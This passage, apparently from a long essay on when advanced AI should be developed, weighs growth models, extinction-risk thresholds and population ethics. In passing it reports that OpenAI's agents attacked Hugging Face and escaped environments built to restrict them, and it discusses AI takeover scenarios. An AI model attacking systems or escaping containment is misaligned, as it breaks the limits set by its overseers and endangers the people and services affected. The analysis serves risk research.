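Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case for speed is also weaker for transition risk. If doubling the pace of development doubles the yearly risk, the total stays the same, because development takes half as long. If it more than doubles the yearly risk, the total rises. That could easily happen with AI if companies built new systems faster than anyone could test them. They find that a good government response makes it more likely that speed lowers total risk, but this depends partly on one safety measure covering many experiments at once, as monitoring wastewater for new diseases does, unlike safety equipment that every laboratory has to buy.

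Two further assumptions limit what the argument implies for AI. The first is that all technologies speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that it may be better to support vaccines while discouraging the tools for engineering pathogens. The second is that protective measures improve faster when other technology does. In one of their examples, protective measures instead improve with time, however fast other technology advances, and speeding up that technology can make catastrophe certain where survival had been possible. AI resembles this example if safety researchers mainly need time, but it is closer to their main model if researchers need more capable systems to study, as Amodei and Bostrom think.

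The other assumption is that governments respond well. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that bad policy could reduce or reverse the benefit of speed, and they cite Shulman and Thornley's argument that present policy is far from ideal. They also say their argument is not a case against regulation, because growth in their model makes the world safer largely by bringing strict regulation sooner. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) is more cautious, concluding from related growth models that richer societies should give safety more weight relative to faster growth.

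In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and "may easily be high". 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter's commentary on the paper, infers that pausing merely prolongs exposure to danger. That doesn't follow, because according to a passage the newsletter quotes, the safest growth rate can be finite, and growth faster than that would add risk. Technology as a whole can also keep advancing while one dangerous part slows down.

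### Whether AI would lower the other risks

These arguments for speed depend on the premise that AI would protect humanity from other dangers. McAleese derives the premise from a definition, under which a superintelligence that shares human goals is not dangerous itself and is powerful enough to prevent every other catastrophe. But the people who control it must also want to use it that way. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a group might use moderately capable AI to take over a country or an AI company. A later superintelligence could not undo this, because the group would control it.

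Less capable AI may also make the other risks worse before any protective system exists. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argued that AI could do this without reaching human-level general intelligence, for example by weakening information security. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents supports this concern. Skill at finding security flaws can also help defenders, as when OpenAI repaired the flaws its agents found during the September pause. A severe cyberattack is unlikely to kill everyone by itself, but it could contribute to another catastrophe, for example by disrupting the response to a pandemic.

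Defence is harder in biology. An AI that helps scientists design vaccines may also help someone design a pathogen, and a vaccine then has to go through trials, production and distribution while the disease spreads. McAleese notes that only a few states have ever had access to nuclear weapons, whereas synthetic biology might one day let almost anyone cause an existential catastrophe.

If AI increases other existential risks, whether that is a reason to slow down depends on which AI systems create the danger. If existing models already raise the risk and a superintelligence would remove it, waiting becomes more dangerous. A pause would stop companies from training stronger models, but people could still misuse the ones they had. If the danger would come from models that nobody has built yet, slowing their development postpones it.

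Suppose the other risks amount to 0.02% a year now, but will rise to 0.5% a year once AI can help design pathogens, and stay there until a protective superintelligence exists. A ten-year delay would add about 0.2 percentage points of risk if it came before that stage, and about 5 if it came during it. Under these assumptions, it would be best to pause early and get through the dangerous stage quickly.

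This is nearly the opposite of Bostrom's "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Researchers might still learn enough from the finished system to outweigh the extra exposure. But Gan's scenario shows how dangerous a late pause could be if the system is a threat while it is running. The scenario uses an assumption from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. A 12-month pause at the start adds less than two percentage points of risk while it lasts, because the early models are fairly safe. By the end of development, running the most capable model for a month would carry about a 45% chance of catastrophe if the danger stayed at that level.

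These figures depend on the Project's judgments and Gan's assumptions about how danger grows, so they are not independent evidence. They still show that a late pause is safe only if developers can study the system without letting it act freely, but OpenAI's agents have already escaped from environments built to restrict them.

Governments can also lower the background hazard without superintelligence, for example through better disease surveillance or nuclear arms control. If launch risk falls by 10% a year, halving that hazard from 0.1% to 0.05% a year would lengthen the best wait by about six and a half years. McAleese considers work on other existential risks one of the few policies likely to help in almost any scenario, partly because it gives humanity more time to make AI safe.

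## Whether explosive growth can outweigh the risk of catastrophe

Besides saving lives, advanced AI might make people enormously richer. Maximin gives this possibility little weight because forgone growth matters under it only if life without that growth is terrible. Under expected utility, however, an advocate of speed could argue that even a small chance of unlimited wealth is worth a large risk of extinction.

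The economist Martin Weitzman made the opposite argument about climate change, that a small chance of an unlimited loss could outweigh everything else in a cost-benefit analysis. The two arguments are not symmetrical, because extra money matters less to people as they grow richer and more as they grow poorer.

### How an unlikely disaster can dominate the average

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asks how much people should give up today to make the world slightly richer in about two centuries. The answer depends on marginal utility, the value of a little extra consumption. Weitzman sets consumption today to 1 and assumes that marginal utility at consumption *C* is *C*^(−*γ*), where *γ* is risk aversion. If *γ* is 2 and consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much as it is now. Without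 discounting for time, a guaranteed extra unit of future consumption is worth the average of *C*^(−*γ*) over all possible futures.

His argument has four steps:

1. Suppose the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve with a known spread. Very low consumption is then so improbable that the average is finite.
2. In fact, nobody knows the spread. People have to estimate it from past observations, and no finite number of observations rules out a much larger one.
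3. Averaging over all the spreads that remain possible gives a curve with fat tails, meaning that extreme outcomes become rarer so slowly that they can dominate the average.
4. As consumption approaches zero, marginal utility rises faster than probability falls, so the average is infinite.

Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem. Two falls in consumption illustrate the fourth step, one by a factor of 22,000 and the other by a factor of 485 million, which is twice as large in logarithms. If *γ* is 2, marginal utility is 485 million times higher after the larger fall than after the smaller one. On a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the larger fall is about 10^65 times less likely, so it adds almost nothing to average marginal utility. On a fat-tailed curve that shrinks with the tenth power of distance, the larger fall is only about 1,000 times less likely, so it adds far more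 than the smaller one. More data would make the tail thinner, but for large enough falls, marginal utility would still rise faster than probability shrinks.

Weitzman roughly guessed that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually bring a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He admitted that these figures were extremely crude, but he thought that the less people know about extreme outcomes, the more those outcomes matter to anyone averse to risk.

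The infinite result depends on four assumptions:

- Consumption can fall arbitrarily close to zero.
- Marginal utility rises without limit as it does so.
- Nobody has prior knowledge that makes a very large spread extremely unlikely.
- The evidence about the spread is finite.

Weitzman himself gives up the first. He adds a minimum level of consumption, *D*, below which people die, and derives it from *λ*, the rate at which a society would trade consumption for a lower risk of its own destruction:

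*D* = [1 + (*γ* − 1)*λ*]^(−1/(*γ* − 1)).

For one person's life, *λ* is about 100 times yearly consumption, which puts the minimum at about 1% of today's consumption if *γ* is 2. For a whole civilization, *λ* might be 1,000 or more, which lowers the minimum to 0.1%. If marginal utility today is 1, a 1% chance of falling to the minimum adds about 100 to expected marginal utility in the first case and about 10,000 in the second. Expected marginal utility is now finite, but it depends on *λ*, which nobody knows. The exact theorem is that for any finite amount of evidence, expected marginal utility grows without limit as *λ* does.

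Weitzman thinks we may not need a special rule for unknown probabilities because of this, since ordinary expected utility already gives great weight to catastrophes that people know little about. Someone who wants to be cautious but is willing to settle on a single probability distribution could therefore rely on his theorem instead of maxmin expected utility.

### Critics and the case for limits on utility

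Most critics attack the dismal theorem's assumptions. Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agrees that the choice of probability distribution matters but concludes that the theorem's conditions are too restrictive to cover a wide range of uncertain situations. Pindyck (2011), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, objects that marginal utility cannot sensibly be infinite. If it is bounded, expected marginal utility is finite even with fat tails, and a thin-tailed forecast can sometimes justify more spending on prevention than a fat-tailed one.

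An invented example shows how this can happen. One forecast gives a 2% chance that consumption falls by 90%, and no chance of anything worse. Another gives a 1% chance of a 90% fall and a 0.1% chance of a 99.9% fall. If *γ* is 2 and marginal utility has no limit, these disasters add 2 to expected marginal utility under the first forecast and 1,001 under the second. If marginal utility cannot exceed 100, they add 2 under the first and 1.1 under the second.

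The theorem can also be partly tested. Anthoff and Tol, in *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, estimated how fat the tails are in calculations of the harm from carbon emissions. Two of the three climate-economy models they examined did not support the theorem. The third supported it at low discount rates, and earlier published estimates gave the theorem qualified support.

Weitzman (2011) replied that he was far more committed to his basic ideas than to the technical details. His original paper already had an answer to Pindyck: replacing infinity with a finite limit leaves a very large number that depends on where one puts the limit. This answer is good if the limit is arbitrary, but weaker if there is a natural worst outcome whose value people can estimate.

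Infinite values cause trouble for expected utility theory. Arrow and Priebsch (2014), in *Bliss, Catastrophe, and Rational Policy*, start from the St. Petersburg paradox, a game that pays 1 ducat with probability 1/2, 2 ducats with probability 1/4, 4 ducats with probability 1/8, and so on. The average payoff is infinite, yet no sensible person would pay 20 ducats to play. If a gamble had infinite expected utility, then a one-in-a-billion chance of playing it, with a terrible outcome otherwise, would be better than a good life for certain, which contradicts one of the theory's axioms. Users of the theory must therefore either exclude such gambles, which means excluding some fat-tailed distributions, or bound utility. Savage at first called bounded utility reasonable but mathematically awkward, apparently without noticing that his own axioms required it.

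Arrow and Priebsch put limits on utility at both ends. Weitzman's utility function cannot have both limits, because risk aversion, *γ*, is the same at every level of consumption. If *γ* is above 1, utility has a ceiling but falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. If *γ* is below 1, utility has a floor but no ceiling. If *γ* is exactly 1, utility has neither. Roughly, utility can have both limits only if risk aversion is below 1 for the very poor and above 1 for the very rich.

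### Why unlimited wealth justifies only a limited risk

To compare extra wealth with extinction, we need to value a year of life. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) estimates this value from the money people require to accept small risks of death. For an American, a year of life comes to about $250,000, roughly six times yearly consumption of $40,000.

If extinction has a utility of 0 and consumption today is 1, a year of life today is worth 6 units. At *γ* = 2, a year at consumption *c* is worth 7 − 1/*c*, so however rich people become, it never reaches 7. Unlimited consumption therefore justifies an extinction risk *x* only if

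(1 − *x*) × 7 > 6,

which means a risk below about 14%. At *γ* = 3, the ceiling is 6.5 and the highest justified risk is about 8%. In general, the limit for any *γ* above 1 is 1/(1 + (*γ* − 1)*v*), where *v* is the value of a year of life today. At *γ* = 1, a year is worth 6 + ln *c*, which economists call logarithmic utility, and there is no ceiling.

| Consumption after AI | Highest justified risk at *γ* = 1 | At *γ* = 2 | At *γ* = 3 |
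|---|---|---|---|
| Twice today's | 10% | 8% | 6% |
| 10 times | 28% | 13% | 8% |
| 55 times | 40% | 14% | 8% |
| A million times | 70% | 14% | 8% |
| Unlimited | any risk below 100% | 14% | 8% |

At *γ* = 2, the first doubling of consumption brings half the benefit that wealth can ever bring. But the limit rises steeply as *γ* approaches 1, to 25% at *γ* = 1.5 and about 63% at *γ* = 1.1.

The limits hardly depend on assuming constant risk aversion. For example, the utility function *c*/(*c* + 0.2) has a floor and a ceiling, as Arrow and Priebsch recommend, and implies that a year of life today is worth six times annual consumption. Under this function, unlimited wealth justifies a risk of up to 17%. Marginal utility at zero consumption is finite, at 36 times today's level, so the dismal theorem does not apply.

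Uncertainty about the spread of outcomes makes both enormous gains and enormous losses more likely. But at *γ* = 2, the gain from higher consumption has a limit, however fat the upper tail is. A 1% chance of infinite consumption adds at most 0.01 units, which an extra 0.17 percentage points of extinction risk would cancel.

If *γ* is below 1, the gain can be infinite, and then any fat upper tail of the kind in Weitzman's theorem dominates the calculation. With logarithmic utility and his fat tails, expected utility is usually still finite, although expected marginal utility is infinite. If both tails were much fatter, the expected gain and the expected loss could both be infinite. Their sum would then be undefined, and we could not use expected utility to compare the options.

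Unlike the loss in Weitzman's theorem, the loss from extinction is finite, at 6 units for each year of life lost. The main uncertainty is the probability of extinction, which cannot exceed 100%. Disagreement about AI therefore matters less in the far tail than in the ordinary range of forecasts, from 0% to 70%.

The dismal theorem could still apply if AI left people alive in conditions worse than death. At *γ* = 2, life becomes worse than death when consumption falls below a seventh of today's level. At 1% of today's level, a year of life is worth −93, so the loss is more than 16 times the loss from extinction. Weitzman rules this out by assuming that people whose consumption falls below his minimum die.

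Two objections could raise the limit on justified risk. One is that the poor gain more from growth. Jones points out that people with low consumption should be more willing to gamble, and at *γ* = 2 someone with half the American average would accept a risk of up to 29% for unlimited consumption. The other objection comes from Philip Trammell. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, a forum post extending Jones's work, explains his point that someone with infinite wealth today can live better than someone with infinite wealth a thousand years ago because there are better things to buy. If AI invented products that doubled the ceiling from 7 to 14, the highest justified risk would be 57%. The 14% limit therefore applies to larger quantities of things people already value and might not cover new kinds of benefit.

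### How long Jones would run the AI

In his first model, Jones lets society choose how long to run a powerful AI. Each year of use adds 10% growth in consumption and a 1% chance of extinction. For simplicity, he assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once and that consumption then stays constant. Jones says he made up the 1% figure and chose 10% growth to give AI the benefit of the doubt.

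Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as the growth rate is higher than the extinction risk times the value of a year of life, measured relative to consumption. At first, a year of life is worth 6 times consumption, so a 1% extinction risk means an expected loss of 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain from growth. This ratio rises as people grow richer, and society should stop running the AI when it reaches 10.

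| Risk aversion (*γ*) | Best running time | Consumption afterwards | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 times | 2% |

The first row's gain in consumption is huge compared with the roughly 18-fold rise in American income per person since 1870. But accepting a 33% risk for that gain raises expected utility surprisingly little, from 6 to 6.7 units. At a 40% risk, the same gain would leave expected utility unchanged at 6 units.

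If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, the risk from another year is as bad as losing 12% of consumption, while growth adds only 10%. The best choice is then not to start at all three levels of risk aversion. With logarithmic utility, this small change in an invented number shifts the best choice from accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to never starting.

Because this model has no growth without AI, it exaggerates what people would lose by stopping. Houlden's first extension adds ordinary growth of 2% a year and lets the danger arrive gradually. With nearly logarithmic utility, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15. In some other cases, the best choice becomes never using the AI. The correction is smaller if AI brings 30% growth, since ordinary growth is then small by comparison.

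Jones includes ordinary growth in his second model, where society either launches AI once or never does. Consumption grows at 2% a year without AI, and the model discounts future welfare at 2% a year, including the effect of mortality. At *γ* = 2, the future without AI is worth 325 units per person alive today, and an immediate singularity (a jump to infinite consumption) is worth 350. The highest justified risk is therefore 1 − 325/350, or 7.1%, half the earlier figure of 14%. Ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the ceiling on welfare anyway, so AI mainly gets them there sooner.

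Trammell and Aschenbrenner object to models in which stagnation is perfectly safe. Jones's second model has ordinary growth without AI, but no danger of extinction from other causes. Suppose there is a background extinction hazard of 0.1% a year, which a successful launch removes. The future without AI is then worth about 309 units, and the highest justified risk for a singularity rises from 7.1% to 11.7%. Most of this increase comes from protecting people from the background hazard, since the singularity brings the same wealth in both cases.

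### How fast AI might make the economy grow

The case for explosive growth is mainly that machines could do research. In the growth theory used in Jones's slides *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), new ideas make people richer, and the number and quality of human researchers limit how fast ideas arrive. Machines that could do research would remove this limit. Jones estimates that computing power and better algorithms together improve AI about tenfold each year. According to Houlden, the researcher Tom Davidson tentatively estimated in 2021 that there was a 30% chance of growth above 30% a year, lasting at least ten years, before 2100. Growth of 30% a year would make the economy about 14 times larger in a decade.

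The main evidence against explosive growth is the historical record. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, a period that includes the arrival of electricity and the internet. Jones calculates that reaching 10% annual growth would require the number of researchers to grow at least five times as fast as it does now. He also cites research suggesting that AI could slow growth at first, while companies reorganise to use it, as happened with electricity.

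Neither body of evidence is strong. A tenfold yearly improvement in the inputs to AI need not produce faster growth in houses, hospitals or anything else people consume. But if machines can do research, the past 150 years are a poor guide to future growth, because humans did all the research then.

We can use Jones's second model to see how much this dispute matters. In the next table, we assume that AI affects growth but not mortality.

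| Yearly growth with AI | Highest justified risk at *γ* = 1 | At *γ* = 2 | At *γ* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 7% | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 18% | 3.2% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 36% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 30% | 67% | 6.3% | 2.3% |
| Immediate singularity | any risk below 100% | 7.1% | 2.6% |

With logarithmic utility, the dispute over growth matters a great deal, because an optimist who expects 30% growth could accept ten times as much risk as a sceptic who expects 3%. At *γ* = 2, if wealth is the only benefit, even the optimist should refuse a 10% risk of extinction, the median answer in the latest AI Impacts survey. Jones told Stanford GSB Insights (2024) that 10% growth would be "just as good as a singularity". The table supports this claim fairly well at *γ* = 2 or 3.

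Uncertainty about growth lowers the justified risk further. Suppose AI has a 30% chance (a figure borrowed from Davidson) of producing permanent growth of 30% a year, with ordinary growth otherwise. The highest justified risk is then about 2% at *γ* = 2 and 38% with logarithmic utility.

Jones observes that an AI capable of transforming the economy is also the kind most likely to threaten humanity. Someone who expects only 3% growth because they think AI will remain fairly weak should therefore probably assign a lower extinction risk too. It would be inconsistent to combine the benefits of superintelligence with the risks of a much weaker AI, or the reverse.

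### When AI also makes people live longer

Longer lives change the result much more than faster growth does. In Jones's second model, 1% of people die each year without AI. He supposes that AI halves this to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the results at *γ* = 2, along with those for halved mortality without faster growth.

| After a successful launch | Value of the future | Highest justified risk |
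|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 342 | 4.9% |
| Singularity | 350 | 7.1% |
| Ordinary 2% growth, mortality halved | 438 | 26% |
| 10% growth, mortality halved | 458 | 29% |
| Singularity, mortality halved | 467 | 30% |

Halving mortality without extra growth justifies more than three times as much risk as infinite wealth without longer lives. An extra year of life adds at least six units, while extra consumption adds at most one unit to a year. Jones says lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units", since both concern whether people are alive. At *γ* = 3 and with 10% growth, halving mortality raises the justified risk from 1.9% to 26.5%.

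Caring more about the distant future can make people either more or less cautious. Jones tests a lower discount rate for a singularity at *γ* = 2. If AI leaves mortality unchanged, the lower rate reduces the highest justified risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If AI halves mortality, the lower rate raises the highest justified risk from 30% to 91%. The halving cuts the effective discount rate from 0.55% to 0.05% a year, which makes the future about eleven times as valuable.

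This result depends partly on how Jones counts people. His model keeps the birth rate constant, so when fewer people die, the population grows faster forever, and the extra people add to the total. To argue that this growth does not explain the result, he gives an example in which the same number of people are born every year and nobody discounts the future. Doubling their lifespan would then justify a risk of up to 50%. But this also doubles the number of people alive at any time, so the example does not separate longer lives from a larger population. It does show that the threshold can be high without permanent population growth.

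Jones's model, like Bostrom's basic model, treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that rejecting this assumption could justify more caution.

### A justified risk can still be worth postponing

Jones's thresholds, like Bostrom's 97%, apply only to a choice between launching AI and never launching it. Jones notes that it may be best to wait while safety research can still reduce the danger. Houlden tests this with a six-month pause before the launch of an AI that brings 30% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction. The pause lowers that risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. Among the cases Houlden tries, the pause helps only when risk aversion is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause brings the larger reduction in risk. In the best case, it raises the value of the future by 3.27%. In the cases where it doesn't help,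 the loss from delayed growth outweighs the gain in safety.

Houlden then let society choose the length of the pause and originally found that pausing was worthwhile only if safety improved quickly and either risk aversion or the discount rate was low. In August 2025, he reported that his code had sometimes returned a pause that was better than others of similar length but not the best overall. After correcting the code, he found that pausing was optimal in cases where he had originally found that no pause was best. The original table is therefore not good evidence that cautious people have no reason to wait.

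Jones's second model gives a simpler way to compare launching now with launching later. Suppose launch risk is 20% and falls by 10% of its current level each year. Suppose also that consumption grows 2% a year during the wait and that no other disaster can cause extinction.

| After a successful launch | *γ* | Highest justified risk, now or never | Best wait | Launch risk after waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
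| 10% growth | 1 | 36% | 12 years | 5.8% |
| Singularity | 2 | 7.1% | 25 years | 1.4% |
| Singularity, mortality halved | 2 | 30% | 13 years | 5.3% |

In the first and third rows, a 20% risk is low enough to make launching now better than never launching, but waiting more than a decade is better still. The reason is clearest in the second row, where a year without a singularity deprives people of at most one unit, the difference between a year worth 6 and one worth 7. Removing a percentage point of launch risk saves 3.5 units, and the first year of waiting removes about two points. If AI halves mortality, the best wait is shorter because people who die before launch lose the years AI would have given them.

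As in Bostrom's model, the waits depend heavily on how quickly safety improves. If launch risk fell by only 1% of its level each year, the best choice would be to launch immediately in the first and third rows, at a 20% risk of extinction, and never to launch in the second. Ordinary growth would shrink the extra benefit of a singularity by about 2% a year, faster than research could make the launch safer.

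## Existing people or all future people: whose worst case counts

If launch risk is 20% now and falls by 10% a year, the best wait for people alive today is 0.7 years in Bostrom's model. With the same launch risk, the best wait is 29 years if only humanity's survival counts and the background hazard is 0.1% a year. The gap comes from an old disagreement in ethics about whose welfare matters.

Bostrom's model uses the person-affecting view, which counts the welfare only of people who exist now or will exist whatever anyone chooses. The impersonal view also counts the welfare of people whose existence depends on the choice.

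### Making people happy or making happy people

The philosopher Jan Narveson summed up the person-affecting view in 1973 by saying that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. The main argument for it is that a loss must be a loss to someone. If a couple decide not to have a child, no child misses out on life. Likewise, extinction is terrible for the people it kills, but the generations that would have followed never exist to be deprived of anything.

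Narveson thought people have a duty not to create a child whose life would be miserable, even though they have no duty to create a happy one. Without an exception for misery, a defender of the view could not object to creating a world full of suffering people, since none of them would otherwise have existed.

The main argument for the impersonal view is the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit set out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one of his examples, a community uses up its resources, so people live better for two centuries and much worse afterwards. The choice affects who meets whom and when they conceive, so nobody alive after two centuries would have existed if the community had conserved its resources. As long as their lives are worth living, the choice has made none of them worse off, yet it still seems wrong. Parfit took this as a reason to think that the people who might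 exist count even if we cannot harm or benefit any particular one of them.

A slowdown in AI would change people's jobs, homes and relationships, and therefore which people are born. Within a few generations, nearly everyone born would be someone who would not have existed without the slowdown. So almost the only people who will exist whatever anyone chooses are those already alive and some babies on the way.

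Parfit also compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war ends human history. On a strict person-affecting view, the second war is only slightly worse than the first, since it kills 1% more of the population.

On the impersonal view, if we simply add up welfare, an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living can be better than a smaller population of very happy people. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion and spent much of his career looking for a theory that avoids it while keeping his answer to the non-identity problem.

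### The worst case on each view

The table separates two versions of the impersonal view, because the worst case changes if some futures are worse than extinction.

| Whose welfare counts | Worst case of continuing | Worst case of delaying |
|---|---|---|
| People alive today | AI kills everyone soon, which costs each person about 40 years on average | People die of age and disease without the treatments AI would have brought, or another disaster kills them sooner |
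| Everyone who might ever live, if extinction is the worst outcome | AI kills everyone, and no later generation exists | Another disaster kills everyone, or the delay becomes permanent |
| Everyone who might ever live, if misery can be worse than extinction | AI helps someone impose lasting misery, or imposes it itself | A rival, or a regime set up to enforce the delay, imposes lasting misery |

If we leave out other disasters, a delay that eventually ends has the milder worst case in the first two rows. For people alive today, such a delay means living and dying much as people do now. On the impersonal view, a few decades of delay are a very small loss compared with losing every later generation.

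The size of the gap differs enormously between the rows. If extinction takes 40 years of life from each of 8 billion people, the loss is 320 billion years. If humanity could otherwise have lasted another billion years with 10 billion people alive at a time, the loss is about 30 million times larger. The difference in size doesn't affect maximin, but it matters once we use probabilities.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

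Long before his paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom estimated the loss from delay on the impersonal view in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He put the number of stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own, at about 10^13. If each could support 10 billion people, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than 10 trillion potential lives. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10^29 lives a second.

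Bostrom concluded from this that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, although it looks like an overwhelming argument for speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades. Delay would therefore lose only a tiny fraction of what extinction would. He calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. We can get this figure by assuming that the future would last at least a billion years, since 1% of that is 10 million.

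At this exchange rate, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers existential risk by more than one in a billion. However, the rate covers only the time lost, and humanity faces other dangers while it waits. Even a background risk of 0.01% a year is 100,000 times that threshold. The impersonal case for delay therefore depends almost entirely on whether waiting removes more existential risk than it adds.

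Bostrom's conclusion also depends on giving distant lives nearly full weight, although he thought it could survive some discounting. At a constant discount rate of 3% a year, the whole future is worth only about 33 present years, so reducing risk by one percentage point is worth about four months of delay instead of 10 million years.

Bostrom also anticipated the argument for speed in the 2003 paper. He wrote that, on a person-affecting form of utilitarianism, extinction would be a disaster of roughly the same order as world poverty, hunger and disease. He added that some people alive at the time might live long enough to enjoy the benefits of settling space, and that it would be overconfident to put the chance below 1%. Such people would have to balance the risk of dying of old age against that of dying in a catastrophe. His 2026 paper calculates that balance and leaves the impersonal analysis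 for future work. It is consistent with the 2003 paper, but it doesn't give Bostrom's answer to when AI should arrive for someone who cares about future generations.

### When waiting could cost the whole future

On the impersonal view, delay does little harm only if it is temporary. Bostrom warns in the 2026 paper that a moratorium could become a permanent ban, and that enforcing one worldwide could require a system that leads to totalitarian rule. Either outcome could be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived.

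Suppose a ten-year slowdown would cut launch risk from 20% to 7%, and that permanent stagnation would be about as bad as extinction. If the slowdown had more than a 14% chance of becoming permanent, it would lower humanity's chance of a good future. Under maximin, launching and waiting would tie if the slowdown had any chance of becoming permanent.

The impersonal case for delay also assumes that little of value would survive an AI takeover. If every conscious being counts, a civilization of conscious AIs might be worth something even without humans. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, an online essay, considers three moral perspectives and finds that a long delay to align AI with human goals looks clearly beneficial from only one. A critic in the discussion of *The standard case for delaying AI* objects that the author gives no evidence for the very strong claim that an AI civilization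 would have comparable moral value to a human one. The objection is fair, since we don't know whether AIs would be conscious or what their lives would be like. The possibility that they would be conscious reduces the expected loss from a takeover only if their lives would be good on balance. If they would suffer, a takeover could be worse than extinction.

### Pettigrew's argument from risk aversion

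A long future could also be miserable for humans. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Pettigrew 2022) shows that even a tiny chance of this can make a large difference. Longtermists consider improving the long-run future one of the most urgent priorities, and they usually want to prevent extinction. Pettigrew accepts their usual assumption that the best outcome contains the most welfare, but rejects the idea that we must maximize expected welfare.

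His example has four futures. One unit of value is a year of life at an extraordinary level of happiness.

| Future | Value | Probability if nobody intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long and mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10^11 | About 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million |

A donor can pay to lower the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000 or to raise it by the same amount. Either way, the other three probabilities change in proportion. Lowering it is clearly better by expected value, with a gain of about a billion units.

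Pettigrew then replaces expected utility with a theory from the philosopher Lara Buchak, which lets people give extra weight to worse outcomes. Instead of multiplying an outcome's value by its probability, we multiply it by

*R*(chance of doing at least this well) − *R*(chance of doing better).

In his examples, *R*(*x*) = *x*^*k*. If *k* is 1, the result is ordinary expected utility. If *k* is 1.5, a coin toss between 100 units and nothing is worth only about 35 units. This caution is separate from risk aversion (*γ*) in the economic models, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value.

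At *k* = 1.5, the long happy future gets a weight of about 3 in 100 million and the long miserable future gets 15 in 100 million, even though the happy one is 100 times more likely. Preventing extinction makes both futures more likely in the same proportion, so the added risk of misery outweighs the added chance of happiness. A moderately cautious person should therefore prefer to make extinction more likely.

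Pettigrew also argues that this may apply to people who are not cautious. He imagines a lead hiker roped to seven companions who can't be consulted before a dangerous stretch. Five of the eight would want to continue and three to turn back. He thinks the leader should turn back, because we should give extra weight to the more cautious people when others could suffer serious harm. Future populations will probably include many cautious people too.

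Pettigrew considers several ways to avoid the conclusion. One is that art, science and other achievements might make a happy future better, with nothing comparable to make a miserable one worse. At *k* = 1.5, extinction is preferable even if these achievements make the happy future 2.5 times as valuable, and at *k* = 1.6 even if they make it eight times as valuable. The result is less robust if the donor's money can also improve life in the futures where humanity survives. Pettigrew ends undecided. He doesn't want readers to change where they give their money, and he expects many to take the conclusion as a reason to reject one of the premises.

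Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) reject the argument in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*. They see little reason to adopt other people's attitudes to risk, and think a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent better explains the hiker's choice. This duty resembles Häggström's complaint that developers have no consent to risk everyone's lives.

Their second objection is a version of the non-identity problem. Suppose a woman can have a child now, who would face an uncertain life and grow up cautious, or have a different child later, who would have a merely satisfactory life and grow up to love risk. Whichever child she has, that child's attitude to risk implies that she should have had the other, because caution favours the satisfactory life and love of risk favours the uncertain one.

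The third objection matters most for AI. However cautious one is, it is better to replace some chance of a long miserable future with an equal chance of a good or mediocre future than with an equal chance of extinction. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh suggest working directly against dangers such as permanent totalitarianism. They also point out that realistic ways of hastening extinction could make lasting misery more likely, since advanced AI, for example, might leave humanity alive but powerless. So even someone who accepted Pettigrew's reasoning would have no good reason to welcome a reckless AI race.

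His example does show that a cautious person with an impersonal view can't assume that extinction is the worst case. If lasting misery is worse, she has to compare how likely each pace of AI development is to produce it. A slowdown that gives researchers time to prevent takeovers could reduce that danger, while one that requires a permanent worldwide police state could increase it.

### Why people alive today might still want to wait

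People may also want humanity to survive for reasons unrelated to total future welfare. Handfield argues in *A good exit* that the most important reasons to prolong the species come from the particular attachments and projects of its last few generations. On this account, some of the reasons to avoid extinction come from people who already exist.

Even without counting future people, existing people have a strong reason to reduce the danger from AI. Jones (2025) starts from the value American policymakers place on a life, about $10 million. On that basis, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of American output per head. If the danger is spread over two decades, this comes to about 5% of output a year. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its output to address a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

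The calculation assumes that spending the money would remove the risk, a simplification Jones acknowledges in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025). His full model accounts for how effective the spending would be, and he still finds that spending at least 1% of output a year is justified in most of the cases he considers, without giving any weight to future generations.

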